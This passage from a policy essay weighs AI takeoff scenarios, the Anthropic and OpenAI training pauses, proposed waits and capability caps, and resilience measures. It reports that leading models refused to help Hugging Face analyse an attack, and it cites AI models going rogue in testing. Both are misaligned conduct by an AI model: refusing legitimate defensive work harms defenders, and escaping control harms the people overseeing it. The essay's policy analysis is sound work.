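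The paper doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is certain. It accepts that the gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold and that the evidence is mixed. It also acknowledges that a government could abuse emergency powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. These powers would need a trigger, and the paper admits that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely. If governments waited until growth was unmistakable, they could lose much of the time for using the powers.

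### What the pauses achieved

No incident prompted Anthropic's pause, unlike OpenAI's. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work and would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued.

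A six-week delay would use up half of a company's three-month lead. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, the company would also give up progress that now takes more than a year. Companies would therefore lose much more by pausing just when people most needed the time. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its 11-day pause in September already hurt its competitive position. The pauses show that companies will stop for days or weeks, but not that they would stop for a year with a decisive lead at stake.

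Amodei wants Congress to require such restraint. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the article, reports that he would have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a substantially more capable model to improve its successors, and would let regulators extend the wait. He compares the rules to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

This would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. A minimum of that length doesn't by itself prevent a hard takeoff, as the earlier example with a new model every three months showed. It would be more effective combined with a limit on how much each round could add. On the day Amodei published his proposal, OpenAI suggested capping how far AI may surpass people and raising the cap only as safeguards improved. OpenAI did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke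 the rules.

Both proposals have critics. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument about AI is very public. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break competition law, which is one reason to prefer legislation.

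### The case for resilience

People who expect AI to spread slowly generally prefer to make society better at withstanding failures than to restrict development in advance. If the spread takes decades, hospitals, banks and software companies will have time to adapt, and a long delay in development would postpone real benefits to avoid a danger that may never arise.

Hugging Face's response is good evidence for this approach. After detecting the attack, the company analysed it with an open Chinese model because the leading American models refused to help. In Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf says defenders need wide access to nearly the best models within hours or even minutes. In the same article, security engineer Matt Suiche says widely available technology can already carry out similar attacks.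 If so, slowing the leading companies wouldn't remove the threat.

Chan and colleagues also give several reasons society might have time to adapt. AI may become superhuman at mathematics or computer security long before it is superhuman in general. Scientific experiments and supply chains would still take time, and AI could also speed up safety research. No single company or country would dominate if capabilities spread quickly between them.

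Resilience depends on defenders having tools nearly as good as the attacker's. They had such tools in July, but would not with a forty-month gap. The approach also assumes that people can recover from the first serious failure. It is therefore a strong answer to slow diffusion, a partial answer to a fast continuous rise and a poor answer to a sudden jump. People also cannot leave every problem to better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some challenges arrive early and that some opportunities to deal with them close before superintelligent help is available.

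### Policies that suit every view

Most of the researchers Field interviewed agreed about transparency but disagreed about "red lines", limits that developers must not cross. Reports on how much research AI does would be useful whichever forecast is right. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see today's research tools as the start of a feedback loop, while others see something as mundane as replacing paper with spreadsheets. Measurements of how much the tools speed up research could change either group's view.

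Secure computers, prompt incident reporting and rehearsed emergency plans are also worth having whichever view of takeoff is right. They would protect against criminals and ordinary accidents even if there were no takeoff. In a fast continuous rise, they would help people learn from each failure. Before a sudden jump, they might at least keep a dangerous system contained while its developers tested it. According to Clark in *Import AI 473*, RAND has similarly advised the US government to spend money now to keep options open, because so much about the course of a takeoff is unknown.

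Not everyone would support long pauses or caps on capability. Even a six-week delay may seem far too short to someone who expects a sudden jump and unnecessary to someone who expects AI to spread over decades. But both could support building the means to stop a training run and check that it has stopped, since governments can't improvise these in a few weeks and don't have to use them once they exist.
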